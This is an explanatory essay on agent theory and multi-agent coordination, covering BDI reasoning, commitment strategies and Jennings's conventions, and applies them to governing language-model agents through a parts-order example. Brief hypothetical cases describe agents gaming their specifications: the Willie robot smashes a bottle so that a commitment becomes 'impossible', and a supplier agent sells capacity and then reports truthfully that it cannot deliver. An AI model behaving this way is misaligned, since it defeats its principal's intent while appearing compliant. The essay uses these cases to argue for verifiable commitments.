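# Coordination, commitments and norms in multi-agent systems: what they and Wooldridge's account of agents offer to the governance of AI agents

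## What an agent is and why many agents need coordinating

An agent is a computer program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards goals, with some control over its own actions. Researchers have applied the term to personal email filters and air-traffic control systems, and in the 2020s it has come to include programs in which a large language model chooses the steps. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact, whether or not they share an owner or a goal. Researchers who study these systems ask how the agents can produce an orderly result when none of them controls the rest. The same question arises in governance, meaning the rules, checks, incentives and lines of responsibility by which people direct what agents do, whenever agents from different organisations deal with each other.

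Research on multi-agent systems began under the name distributed artificial intelligence. AI researchers held the first workshop on the subject at MIT in 1980. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) recount in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* that the participants chose to study how intelligent problem solvers could coordinate, rather than how to spread one computation over several processors. Wooldridge (2026), in the conference keynote *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, describes the original idea as a team of experts who cooperate on a problem too large for any one of them. The field later widened to cover all interaction between AI systems. Language models have since revived the original idea. Wooldridge points to co-Scientist, a DeepMind system for scientific research with the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago.

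### The 1995 definition

Researchers long used the word "agent" without agreeing on what it meant. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who worked on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers. In their survey *Intelligent agents*, the British computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) feared that the term would become meaningless. They separated a weak notion of agency, which they thought fairly uncontentious, from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent is a hardware or (more usually) software system with four properties.

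Autonomy means the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. A space probe that deals with an unexpected fault without waiting for its ground crew is autonomous, but a payroll program is not, because a clerk starts it and it follows the steps its programmer wrote.

A system has social ability if it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of communication language. The survey opens with an imaginary case in which freak weather knocks out the air-traffic control systems of a country called Ruritania, and the systems of neighbouring countries negotiate among themselves to track and handle the affected flights. The small Unix program xbiff, which watches a user's mailbox and changes an icon when new mail arrives, has no social ability. Wooldridge points out in a later textbook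 chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, that exchanging data is not enough for social ability. Other parties have their own goals, so an agent with social ability may have to work out what they want, bargain with them, or pay them.

Reactivity means that the system perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time. A thermostat does this crudely by switching the heating on when the room is too cold. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form that a machine can run, is not reactive. It computes an output from its input and relies on the relevant conditions staying the same in the meantime.

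Pro-activeness means taking the initiative towards goals as well as responding to events. In another of the survey's imaginary cases, a personal assistant program detects an email accepting its user's paper for a conference and starts looking into travel without being asked. An ordinary word processor acts only when its user tells it to.

How much of this a program needs to count as an agent is partly a matter of choice, and the same people chose differently at different times. In the textbook chapter, Wooldridge counts thermostats and programs like xbiff as agents, though not as intelligent ones. Jennings and colleagues don't count these as agents at all, because they cannot act flexibly. Jennings and colleagues also exclude MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections, because it neither sensed nor acted on anything itself. A user typed in the facts and read the advice.

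Wooldridge also describes agents mathematically. If the environment passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, an agent is a function that takes the whole sequence of states so far and returns an action, aₙ = *action*(s₀, …, sₙ). A thermostat is a special case, because its action depends only on the present state. The environment is a second function, *env*(sₙ, aₙ), which returns the set of states that could come next. If that set always has exactly one member, the agent can predict what its actions will do. Usually it has several, so the agent influences what happens without controlling it, and the same action may succeed one time and fail another. To guarantee something about an agent, such as that a reactor controller never lets the reactor blow up, one has to show that it holds in every sequence of states and actions that the two functions allow. This is harder when other agents share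 the environment, because they also change its state.

Wooldridge and Jennings observe that many AI researchers use the stronger notion of agency, in which an agent has the four properties and its designers also describe or build it using mental concepts such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. To answer the objection that this treats machines as people, Wooldridge and Jennings draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

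The difficulty with that defence is that almost anything qualifies. Yoav Shoham's example is a light switch, which one could consistently describe as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description is useless because we already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch. Mental terms can be more useful for a complicated system. A full technical description of a computer may exist and still be no help in explaining why a menu appears when someone clicks on an icon. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore take an agent in the strong sense to be a system whose simplest consistent description needs mental terms. That description must include at least one attitude about information, such as belief, and at least one that guides action, such as desire, intention or commitment. The belief-desire-intention models of the 1980s and 1990s used these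 terms in working designs. In this usage, saying that a supplier's program believes a delivery will be late means that the description helps to predict what the program will do, and implies nothing about whether the program has experiences.

### Objects and agents

Programmers often saw nothing new in agents, because they already had objects, the building blocks of languages such as Java. An object bundles data with procedures, known as methods, and communicates with other objects by passing messages. It can keep its data private, which gives it some control over its own state, but it has no such control over its behaviour, because once a programmer has made a method public, any other object can run it at any time.

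Wooldridge distinguishes agents from objects by who decides whether an action is performed. When one object calls another's method, the caller decides. An agent can only ask another agent to act, and the agent that receives the request may refuse, because the action may not be in its interests. Wooldridge repeats a slogan for this difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." He adds that the standard object model offers no help in combining reactive, pro-active and social behaviour, and that each agent has its own thread of control, so it keeps running while the others run.

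A programmer could object that an object's author can write a refusal into the method itself. Wooldridge grants this, but answers that such a refusal is not part of the basic object model. The answer is fair, but it also shows that the contrast has less to do with programming technique than with ownership. The people who build a system out of objects normally design all of them, and can assume that the objects serve one goal. Nobody can assume that when different organisations have built the agents, and a program that did whatever any caller asked would be a liability to its owner.

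### Language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions and other software connects it to tools and memory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, divides such an agent into a model, which plans and reasons about the task; a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input; and a scaffold, which gives the model access to particular tools and services. The report calls this system an agent because it works in a loop, in which it acts, receives the result and can change its approach. A system that only answers a prompt or follows a fixed workflow does not qualify.

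*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) identifies two consequences for anyone supervising such a system. First, the model determines which actions the agent takes, how many and in what order while the agent is running, so two runs on the same task may take different paths. Second, early steps affect later ones. Data that an agent retrieves at the start may end up in an email it sends at the end, so a supervisor cannot judge the email without knowing what came before it.

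Researchers have applied the 1995 definition to these systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies agentic systems by characteristics drawn from the weak notion, and treats agency as a matter of degree. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) finds that language-model agents can react to their surroundings and show some initiative, especially with added planning modules, and that natural language gives them a powerful way to interact with others. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) agree that these agents are reactive and pro-active but argue that they lack native social behaviour. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) criticises current research for concentrating on what a single agent can do, when any environment worth acting in already contains other agents, human and artificial,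 with their own objectives.

### Why agents need coordinating

Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* defines coordination as the process by which an agent reasons about its own actions and the expected actions of others, so that the group acts coherently. The definition concerns the agents' reasoning, so an observer who sees only their actions can easily be misled. Suppose that people are sitting in a park when a sudden downpour sends them all running to the same tree. Each is only trying to stay dry, so they have not coordinated. If they were dancers whose choreography brought them together at the tree, their movements could be identical but would be coordinated. Agents that are coordinating can also look uncoordinated. Two robots may each plan around the other and still collide at an exit because one has misread where the other is going.

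Jennings gives three reasons why agents need coordination. First, their actions depend on each other. When people build a house, decisions about the size and position of the rooms affect the wiring and plumbing. Two robots that try to pass through a narrow door at the same time will block it. Second, the group may have to meet a global constraint, a condition on the result as a whole. A building team may have a budget of £250,000, and if every member simply does the best possible job on one part, the total will probably exceed it. Third, there may be no single agent with the skill, resources or information to do the whole job. A diagnosis may need one specialist's knowledge of heart disease and another's of blood disorders, and there may be historical or political reasons not to merge their knowledge into a single system.

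Coordination can help even where none of these reasons applies, since two searchers who share what they find may locate a lost object more than twice as fast as one. Coordination would be easy if every agent knew everything about the others' goals and actions and had unlimited computing power. In any community of reasonable size, that would take too much communication and computation, so each agent works from a partial and somewhat inaccurate view.

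The difficulty of the remaining problem depends a great deal on who owns the agents. Much early research assumed a closed system, in which one owner designs or selects all the agents. Jennings and colleagues describe one branch, distributed problem solving, in which designers built every interaction strategy into the system from the start. Researchers could then also assume benevolence, meaning that agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask. A company that runs a team of language-model agents on its own software is in roughly this position. If two agents get in each other's way, the company can reprogram either.

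An open system is one that agents built by different parties can join and leave. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and different principals may want incompatible things. No party can inspect or correct all of the agents, or safely assume that they are benevolent. A business can involve both open and closed systems, as when a purchasing agent from a company's closed internal team trades with other firms' agents.

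### An order for 1,000 parts

A small example shows most of the difficulties of coordinating agents. A manufacturer's agent needs 1,000 parts by Friday and orders them from a supplier's agent. A carrier's agent is to deliver them. Each agent has a different owner. On Wednesday the supplier's agent learns that the supplier can make only 600.

All three of Jennings's reasons apply. The deadline and the quantity are global constraints, and none of the three firms can meet them alone. The firms' actions also depend on each other. In a later paper, *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, Jennings distinguishes strong dependencies, which must hold if the dependent goal is to succeed, from weak ones, which only help or hinder it. Either kind may run in one direction or both. The carrier cannot deliver parts that the supplier has not made, so its dependency on the supplier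 is strong. It runs one way, because the supplier can make parts whether or not a lorry comes.

The cost of the shortfall will depend largely on who knows about it on Wednesday. With two days' warning, the manufacturer might buy 400 parts elsewhere, accept a part-delivery or change its production plan, and the carrier might send a smaller lorry. But the supplier may prefer to stay quiet, in case the manufacturer takes the whole order to a competitor. If one company owned all three agents, it could program them to report such problems. Here no one has the authority to do that, and the supplier's agent, being autonomous, can decline a request.

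Researchers have proposed five ways to coordinate agents. The agents can do it through their own reasoning, if each one settles on a plan, keeps checking whether the plan still makes sense, and considers the other agents when changing it. They can make public promises that record what the supplier owes the manufacturer and on what conditions, so that outsiders can check whether the supplier has kept them without examining any agent's program. Institutions can set norms and use software that blocks or penalises forbidden actions. Incentives can coordinate the agents if the terms of trade make prompt disclosure the supplier's most profitable choice. Finally, a central coordinator can assign the work, track its progress and change the plan when 400 parts go missing.

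## How an autonomous agent decides and when it drops a plan

Once the supplier's agent knows it will be 400 parts short, it might carry on as before, look for another way to fill the order, or give the order up. Its choice depends on how its programmers built its decision-making. One long line of research tries to make multi-agent systems orderly through the design of each agent's decision-making, because others can base their plans on an agent that settles on a course of action, keeps to it, and abandons it only for good reasons.

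### Deciding what to achieve, and how

The theory began in philosophy, where Michael Bratman described practical reasoning as weighing competing options in light of what an agent believes and cares about. Practical reasoning leads to action, whereas theoretical reasoning leads to belief. Wooldridge's lecture slides, *Practical Reasoning Agents*, divide practical reasoning into two activities. In deliberation, an agent decides what state of affairs to bring about, which produces intentions. In means-ends reasoning, it works out how to bring that state about, which produces plans. The supplier's agent deliberates when it chooses between the manufacturer's order and another customer's, and it uses means-ends reasoning when it works out which machines to run on which days.

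An intention is stronger than a desire. In Bratman's example, a person's desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with their other desires. Once they intend to play, the matter is settled, and when the afternoon comes they normally just go.

Wooldridge's textbook chapter illustrates intention with a graduate choosing a career. A graduate who intends to become an academic will apply for PhD places and try a second university if the first rejects them. The intention rules out conflicting options and lets the graduate make further plans on the assumption that it will succeed. It also persists, but not forever. A graduate who chose academia because it looked easy no longer has a reason to continue after discovering that academics have to teach.

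Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue that a program should settle some things in advance because its computing power is limited. An agent with no such limit could work out the best available action at every instant. A real agent needs time to deliberate, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine the assumptions it started from. Intentions reduce the work by ruling out options. If the supplier's agent has set aside Thursday's machine time for the manufacturer, it need not consider any other job that would use the same hours.

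### The control loop

The belief-desire-intention model, or BDI model, turns this account into a design for a program. The agent holds a set of beliefs, B, which may be false. Its desires, D, are the options it sees as open to it, and its intentions, I, are the options to which it has committed itself. In *Practical Reasoning Agents*, Wooldridge builds the program up from a simple loop:

1. The agent takes in a new observation, ρ, and revises its beliefs: B := *brf*(B, ρ).
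2. It works out its options from its beliefs and existing intentions: D := *options*(B, I).
3. It keeps, drops or adopts intentions: I := *filter*(B, D, I).
4. It makes a plan for achieving them: π := *plan*(B, I).
5. It carries out the plan and returns to the start.

Suppose the manufacturer's order arrives on Monday. The supplier's agent could accept or decline it. The agent accepts and plans to make 250 parts a day until Thursday. In Wooldridge's chapter, every intention that the filter in step 3 produces must be either one the agent already held or one of its current options. This constraint matters to anyone who later examines the agent's conduct, because it rules out intentions from any other source.

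The fault in this loop is that the agent carries out its whole plan without checking for changes, so it would carry on as planned even if a machine broke down on Wednesday. Wooldridge first has the agent perform one action at a time, observe the result, and make a new plan if the rest of the old one is no longer sound. The supplier's agent would now notice the breakdown and might schedule overtime, but it would not check whether it could still fill the order at all. Wooldridge therefore adds a test after each action, so that the agent stops working on an intention once it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

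Even then, the agent would not notice that an intention had become pointless or that a better option had appeared. It could notice both by reviewing and filtering its options again after every action, but deliberation takes time, and an agent that is always deliberating may get nothing done. An agent that seldom deliberates may keep working towards something it can no longer achieve or no longer has a reason to achieve.

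Wooldridge's last addition is a function, *reconsider*(I, B), that determines whether the agent deliberates. It works correctly if it triggers deliberation when deliberating would change the agent's intentions and skips it otherwise. The function is worth having only if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it replaces.

Programmers have built working agents along these lines. In one well-known design, the Procedural Reasoning System, the agent chooses its plans from a library instead of inventing them. Each plan has a goal, the conditions under which it applies, a series of steps, and sometimes instructions for what to do if it fails. The agent can use only the plans in the library, so its owner can limit what it does by choosing which plans to include.

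### When an agent may give up

The loop needs a rule for when an intention ends. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, supplied one by defining a persistent goal. In their notation, an agent x has a persistent goal p when

(P-GOAL x p) ≡ (GOAL x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER p))]

In the formula, the agent has the goal that p should become true later and believes that p is not true now. The part in square brackets is the commitment: the agent can give up the goal only after it comes to believe either that p is true or that p will always be false (□ means "always"). In another version, the agent holds its goal relative to a reason, and may also drop the goal when it believes that the reason no longer applies. Jennings gives the same three grounds, that a commitment is satisfied, unattainable or no longer motivated,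 as a sample convention for reviewing commitments.

In his slides, Wooldridge uses a household robot called Willie to show why each ground for dropping a commitment matters. Willie agrees to fetch a beer but decides to do something else and never brings it. After the manufacturer modifies the robot, it agrees to fetch a beer and brings it even though its owner has since told it not to bother. After another modification, Willie picks up the owner's last bottle, smashes it on the way over and leaves. It explains that its specification let it drop any commitment that had become impossible.

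The first Willie has no real commitment to bringing the beer. The second needs a way to drop the task when its owner no longer wants the beer. The last robot followed the drop rule, so the fault must lie in what it did while it was still committed. The filter in its control loop should have rejected smashing the bottle as incompatible with the intention to deliver it. The supplier's agent could similarly sell Thursday's machine time to a better-paying customer and then truthfully report that it cannot make the manufacturer's parts.

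Cohen and Levesque built intentions out of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) made intention a separate attitude, as basic as the other two. It represents a possible world as a tree with one past and a branching future. The branches are the actions the agent could choose. The environment determines whether an action succeeds or fails, and labels on the branches record the outcome. An agent that is unsure which world it is in considers several trees possible and believes whatever is true in all of them. Its goals correspond to parts of these trees, and its intentions correspond to parts of the goal trees.

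So an agent cannot intend to reach an outcome unless it believes that some branch leads there. But it does not have to intend everything it foresees. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain it will hurt need not intend the pain. Similarly, the supplier's agent can intend to run its machines overnight without intending the larger electricity bill.

### Three kinds of commitment on Wednesday

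Rao and Georgeff used this logic to define three strategies for keeping intentions. An agent with blind commitment satisfies

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ))

Here φ is the intended result, ◇ means "eventually", "inevitable" means on every branch of the future, and U means "until". So an agent that intends φ to come about keeps that intention on every branch until it believes φ is true. The other two strategies change only what follows the U, and in them "optional" means on at least one branch.

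| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | After the U |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has succeeded | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it could | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Let φ be the delivery of 1,000 parts by Friday. With blind commitment, Wednesday's news changes the supplier's plans but not its intention. The agent pays for overtime, tries to buy parts at any price, and on Saturday is still trying to meet a deadline that has passed. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent puts things off for ever, so every intention must end at some point. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. If it cannot fill the order, it can drop the intention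 only by falsely believing that it has delivered the parts. Rao and Georgeff can exclude false beliefs by adding an axiom that whatever the agent believes is true, but they admit that real agents would often find this hard to satisfy.

A single-minded agent's next step depends on what else it believes. If it thinks another factory could sell it 400 parts, it still sees a branch on which the manufacturer gets the full order, so it keeps the intention and makes a new plan. If it sees no such branch, it drops the intention. Because the test depends on the agent's beliefs, an agent with an out-of-date list of suppliers might honestly abandon an order it could have filled. The rule also doesn't require the agent to deliver the 600 parts it can make. Delivering only those would be a new intention, and the agent would have to deliberate again to reach it.

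An open-minded agent can also take account of cost. If the extra 400 parts would cost more than the whole order is worth, the open-minded agent could stop, while the single-minded one would have to keep trying. But the open-minded agent could also have dropped the order on Tuesday, with every machine working, because another customer had offered a better price. That flexibility would benefit the supplier but harm the manufacturer. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen. None of these strategies requires the supplier's agent to tell anyone what it has decided. Rules for joint commitments, which several agents hold together, add that duty.

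### How often to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested experimentally how much commitment is good for an agent. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette had introduced the year before in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Tileworld simulates a robot on a grid where holes appear and disappear unpredictably, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and its environment. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way for an agent to manage its own reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

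In Kinny and Georgeff's version, an agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every action. The most important variable was γ, the rate at which the world changed relative to the agent's speed.

Wooldridge reports that the better strategy depended on γ, the rate at which the world changed. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did well compared with cautious ones, which wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when an intention would fail and could take advantage of new opportunities.

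Jennings reports the same experiments differently. He says that "in all cases" bold agents beat "normal" agents, which were slightly readier to reconsider, and normal agents beat cautious ones. The two accounts cannot both be right about fast-changing worlds. Wooldridge's is more plausible because it explains the results in both slow- and fast-changing worlds. Jennings also says that a more sophisticated convention is much more valuable in rapidly changing conditions, which would be odd if never reconsidering were always best. The time an agent needs for planning may explain some of the difference. Caution sets a slow planner back more than a quick one, so bold agents could lead at every rate of change in one set of trials and fall behind at high rates in another.

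Either way, the score measured only how well an agent did for itself. In a multi-agent system, an agent's persistence also benefits others. If the supplier's agent reviews the order every minute, it may find better deals, but the carrier cannot safely reserve a lorry. An owner who tunes an agent for its own performance will tend to ignore the effect on others.

### Writing the rule down

Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents. Such specifications are the approach's main contribution to governance, because they replace a vague demand that an agent be reliable with a list of the conditions under which it may abandon or revise a task. The supplier could let its agent drop an order only when the customer has confirmed delivery, when factory records and two outside quotations show that the full quantity cannot be supplied, or when the customer cancels.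 A tester could then give the agent Wednesday's news and check whether it follows the rule.

The choice of strategy also determines whether people can stop the agent. A blindly committed agent will carry on after its principal has changed their mind, as the second Willie did. An agent can avoid this by holding each goal relative to a reason, namely that the principal's instruction still stands. Withdrawing the instruction then gives the agent grounds to drop the goal.

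An agent can also suspend a goal instead of giving it up. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* specifies when an agent may suspend or abort a goal. It covers both goals that an agent achieves once and monitoring goals, such as keeping stock above a certain level, and it proposes the semantics as a basis for verifying that an agent behaves correctly. Suspension would let the supplier's agent stop production while a manager decides what to do, without giving up on the order.

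Such a specification is most useful to someone who can inspect the program. The manufacturer cannot inspect the supplier's agent, so it has no direct way to tell whether the agent really holds an intention it announces.

### Whether real programs have such beliefs

Even the owner may have trouble checking whether an agent follows a rule about what to do when it believes an order is impossible. Such a rule is useful only if something in the program counts as that belief. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, made this objection to logical theories of agents in general. He calls a theory computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete model of computation. Without such an interpretation, he argues, nobody is entitled to claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems.

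The BDI logics are open to the objection. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes φ if φ is true in every world accessible to it, but an engineer cannot tell from this definition which parts of the program's memory determine those worlds. The agent also believes and intends every logically valid formula. No program with limited memory and time could store or derive them all, so a proof about the ideal agent may not hold for the software. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995), acknowledged that formal theories and working systems had developed in parallel "with little or no connection between them".

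One reply is to start from the program. Wooldridge's 1992 doctoral thesis had already used the histories a system produces as it runs to give meaning to statements about belief. Leask's later thesis, *GROVE*, does something similar for the revision of intentions, and defines an agent by constraints and preferences over the ways its plans could unfold. The problem is easier still for software that follows the control loop, because its beliefs (B) and intentions (I) are variables that an inspector can read.

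A language model has no such variables. Any beliefs it has are spread across a vast number of numerical values, and no single entry records that the factory can make 600 parts. A model may write that it intends to deliver 1,000 parts, and that sentence will influence what it does next if the surrounding software feeds it back in. But nothing guarantees that its later actions will match the sentence, whereas the loop guarantees that an agent plans from the contents of I.

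One could still follow Dennett and attribute beliefs and intentions to the model because this helps to predict what it will do. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) defends this practice as a modelling choice. For governance, however, a good prediction is weaker than a guarantee. The supplier may learn from it that its agent will probably keep trying to fill the order, but not that the agent will do so in every run.

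A firmer approach is to keep the commitment outside the model. The software that turns the model's output into actions could record each order, its status and the permitted grounds for closing it. "Intention" would then refer to a definite piece of data, and the rule about dropping it would be grounded in Wooldridge's sense. The model could still fail to work on an order recorded as active, or report that no other factory has parts when it has not asked. So the rule should rest, as far as possible, on things the software can check: a cancellation from the customer, a stock count, a delivery receipt, or a logged request to another factory for the missing 400 parts.

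## Coordination through commitments between agents

With a reliable record of the order, the supplier knows what its own agent is supposed to be doing. The carrier and the manufacturer need that information too, because their plans depend on the parts. Jennings thinks it is impractical, in most realistic applications, for one agent to collect everyone's information and direct the rest. Reports from all the agents would exceed the bandwidth, the controller would become a bottleneck, and the other agents would be unusable if it failed. He prefers to let each agent decide for itself, although agents may then compete for the same machine, do a job twice, or undo each other's work without realising it.

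In 1993 Jennings proposed a general explanation of how agents avoid these problems, which he restated in 1996. He hypothesized that every method of coordination ultimately reduces to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to a course of action, which makes an agent predictable enough for others to plan around. A convention is a rule for when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should then do, so that it can respond when circumstances change.

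### Jennings's formula

The 1996 version sums up the hypothesis in a formula:

coordination = commitments + conventions + social conventions + local reasoning

The plus signs in Jennings's formula only list the components of coordination. Commitments can be conditional, like a pledge to play cricket tomorrow if it is sunny, and they reserve the resources needed to keep them. Jennings sees no fundamental difference between a commitment to oneself, such as a resolution to lose 12 pounds, and a commitment to someone else, such as a promise to fix their car.

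Jennings keeps conventions separate from the commitments they govern. Cohen and Levesque had built the conditions for dropping a goal into their definition of a persistent goal. Jennings objects that their theory therefore cannot describe an agent that fanatically pursues a goal until it succeeds. Keeping the two ideas separate also lets a designer change how a whole system behaves by replacing the convention, without changing the commitments.

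A social convention also specifies whom an agent must tell when a commitment changes. Local reasoning is each agent's ability to use all this information to decide what to do next.

### The goal graph

Jennings uses a graph to represent the work that agents have to coordinate. Each agent has a tree with its main goal at the top and sub-goals below. A goal may require all of its sub-goals (AND) or only one of them (OR). The bottom level contains tasks that an agent can carry out directly, along with the resources they require. Arrows between the trees show where one agent's goals depend on another's.

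In the parts order, the manufacturer's main goal might be to start assembly on Monday. This is an AND goal, because it requires both 1,000 parts and a free assembly line. Getting the parts is an OR goal if the manufacturer can buy them from this supplier or from a competitor. The supplier's tree contains the goals of making the parts and loading them, and the carrier's contains the delivery. Arrows between the three trees could represent each combination of strong or weak and one-way or two-way dependency:

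| | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The carrier cannot deliver parts that the supplier has not made. | The lorry and the supplier's loading crew must be at the dock at the same time. |
| Weak | An early packing list helps the carrier to choose a lorry, but the carrier can manage without one. | Loading is quicker if the supplier and the carrier use the same size of pallet, but each can manage without this. |

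Some dependencies arise only because agents share a resource, and adding more of that resource removes them. If two crews need the same forklift truck, the supplier can buy another. Spending more doesn't remove dependencies between goals, because the carrier can't deliver parts that don't exist.

Agents' need for commitments is clearest with AND goals. If one agent fails to do its part, the others have wasted their work, so it is rational for each to start only if it believes the others will do their parts. With an OR goal, one failure does no harm if several agents are working on the alternatives at once. But to avoid duplication, agents often agree that only one of them will do the job. If that agent fails, another has to take on unexpected work, which may clash with commitments it has made since. A manufacturer that stops looking for other sellers once it has placed its order is in a similar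 position.

A broken commitment can also hurt the agent that others depend on. If the supplier put off a better-paying job to meet Friday's deadline and the manufacturer then cancels, the supplier has delayed that job for nothing.

### Three rules for Wednesday

Jennings gives three sample rules, which would have the supplier's agent do different things on learning that it can make only 600 parts.

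Under the convention based on Cohen and Levesque's three grounds for dropping a commitment, the supplier's agent concludes that it cannot deliver 1,000 parts by Friday, drops the order and turns to other work, without having to tell anyone. The carrier sends a lorry to collect parts that are not there, and the manufacturer discovers the problem on Friday, when it may be too late to buy elsewhere. Jennings considers this convention good enough for goals that do not affect other agents, such as topping up the supplier's own stock of screws.

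The limited-bandwidth social convention is meant for agents with limited capacity to send messages. An agent that satisfies a commitment informs everyone with a related commitment. If it drops one as unattainable or pointless, it must inform the agents whose commitments are strongly related, but it informs those with weakly related commitments only if the communication channels are not overburdened. The carrier depends strongly on the supplier, so the supplier must tell the carrier if it drops its commitment, and the carrier can then cancel the lorry.

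Whether the supplier's agent has to warn the manufacturer depends on whether the manufacturer can get the part elsewhere. Jennings counts a dependency as strong if the other agent is the only source of something essential, and as weak if there are other sources. If nobody else sells the part, the supplier's agent must warn the manufacturer. If competitors sell it, the agent may stay silent when it is busy, even though a warning could be particularly useful to a buyer who can switch suppliers. The classification reflects how much damage a failure does, but it is a poor guide to how useful a warning would be.

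Another gap in the rule is that it applies only after the agent has satisfied or dropped its commitment. A single-minded agent that believes it could still find 400 parts has done neither, so it could keep looking until Friday morning without telling anyone. A manufacturer that wants a warning on Wednesday needs a rule that also requires the agent to report serious doubt. It should ask for that rule when it places the order, since Jennings points out that requesting a resource does not by itself oblige the other agent to report on it. The supplier's agent may accept the proposed convention, refuse it or negotiate a different one.

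The basic joint action convention applies to agents that have formed a team with a joint goal. An agent must inform every other member if its commitment to the goal changes, or if it still wants the goal but no longer wants to pursue it with this team. An agent that learns a teammate's commitment has changed must work out whether the joint commitment is still viable. If the three firms' agents are a team, the supplier's agent has to tell the other two when it gives up on delivering 1,000 parts, even if they depend on it only weakly. It also has to tell them if it decides to deliver the parts in its own van. The carrier's and manufacturer's agents then reconsider, and might settle on 600 parts now and 400 next week.

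None of these rules distinguishes the failure of a plan from the failure of a goal. Jennings had already described a fuller convention, called joint responsibility, that does. Agents that follow it commit to an agreed plan as well as a shared objective. If the plan cannot work, or someone has not carried it out properly, they drop it and try to make another with the same team. If that fails, they look for a different team, and they give up the objective only if no new plan is possible. This convention suits Wednesday's problem best, because it makes the agents replan together while there is still time. Jennings reports that agents using it to manage an electricity network achieved a high degree of coordination even in the most unpredictable situations.

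### What the members of a team share

Teams have stricter duties, so it matters whether a group of agents is a team. Watching them will not settle this, because dancers who run to a tree as part of a performance move just like strangers running there to escape the rain. Jennings concludes that researchers should study coordination by examining each agent's beliefs, goals and commitments. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) describes a similar approach among philosophers, who broadly agree on defining joint action by the states of the agents involved. The paper offers the notion of a collective goal as an alternative.

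It is not enough for each agent to intend to do its own part, because an agent can intend this without sharing the group's aim. Jennings describes an orchestra musician who means to play every note correctly but also plans to make the visiting conductor look ridiculous and spoil the performance.

Jennings shows that the members of a team cannot share a single state of mind, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. Suppose that a team is searching for a lost object. When one member finds it, only that member knows that the team has succeeded, and the others go on searching until they hear. If the team kept all its beliefs about the search in one common structure, its members' beliefs could never diverge, but then no member could notice anything privately. Similarly, on Wednesday the supplier's agent knows that the plan has failed while the other two agents still believe in it.

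Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, developed a theory of joint commitment to address cases where individual intentions are not enough to keep agents coordinated. In their example, driver A leads driver B home, and B will follow until he recognises the way. If each has only an individual intention, A may realise that he does not know where B lives and speed off. Even if both drivers are considerate, A may see B pull over with engine trouble, conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

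The theory extends the single agent's persistent goal to a pair of agents. Agents x and y have a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, when

(JPG x y p q) ≡ (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (WMG x y p))

MB stands for mutual belief, which means that each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The formula requires the agents to mutually believe that p is not yet true (MB x y ¬p) and that they both want it to become true (MG x y p). The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds. Until then, they must continue to mutually believe that each of them has at least a weak goal of p (WMG x y p).

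An agent has a weak goal if it is pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if it has discovered that p is already true or impossible and wants this to become mutually believed. So a member that privately learns of a failure may stop working on the goal, but then has to tell the others. An agent that only suspects its partner of giving up has to keep working.

Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts normally specify something concrete to deliver. Each party must show the other that it has done its part, so it would be strange to hire someone merely to think about a subject. In the parts order, the supplier's duty would end when both sides know that the parts have arrived, which is a good reason to require a receipt.

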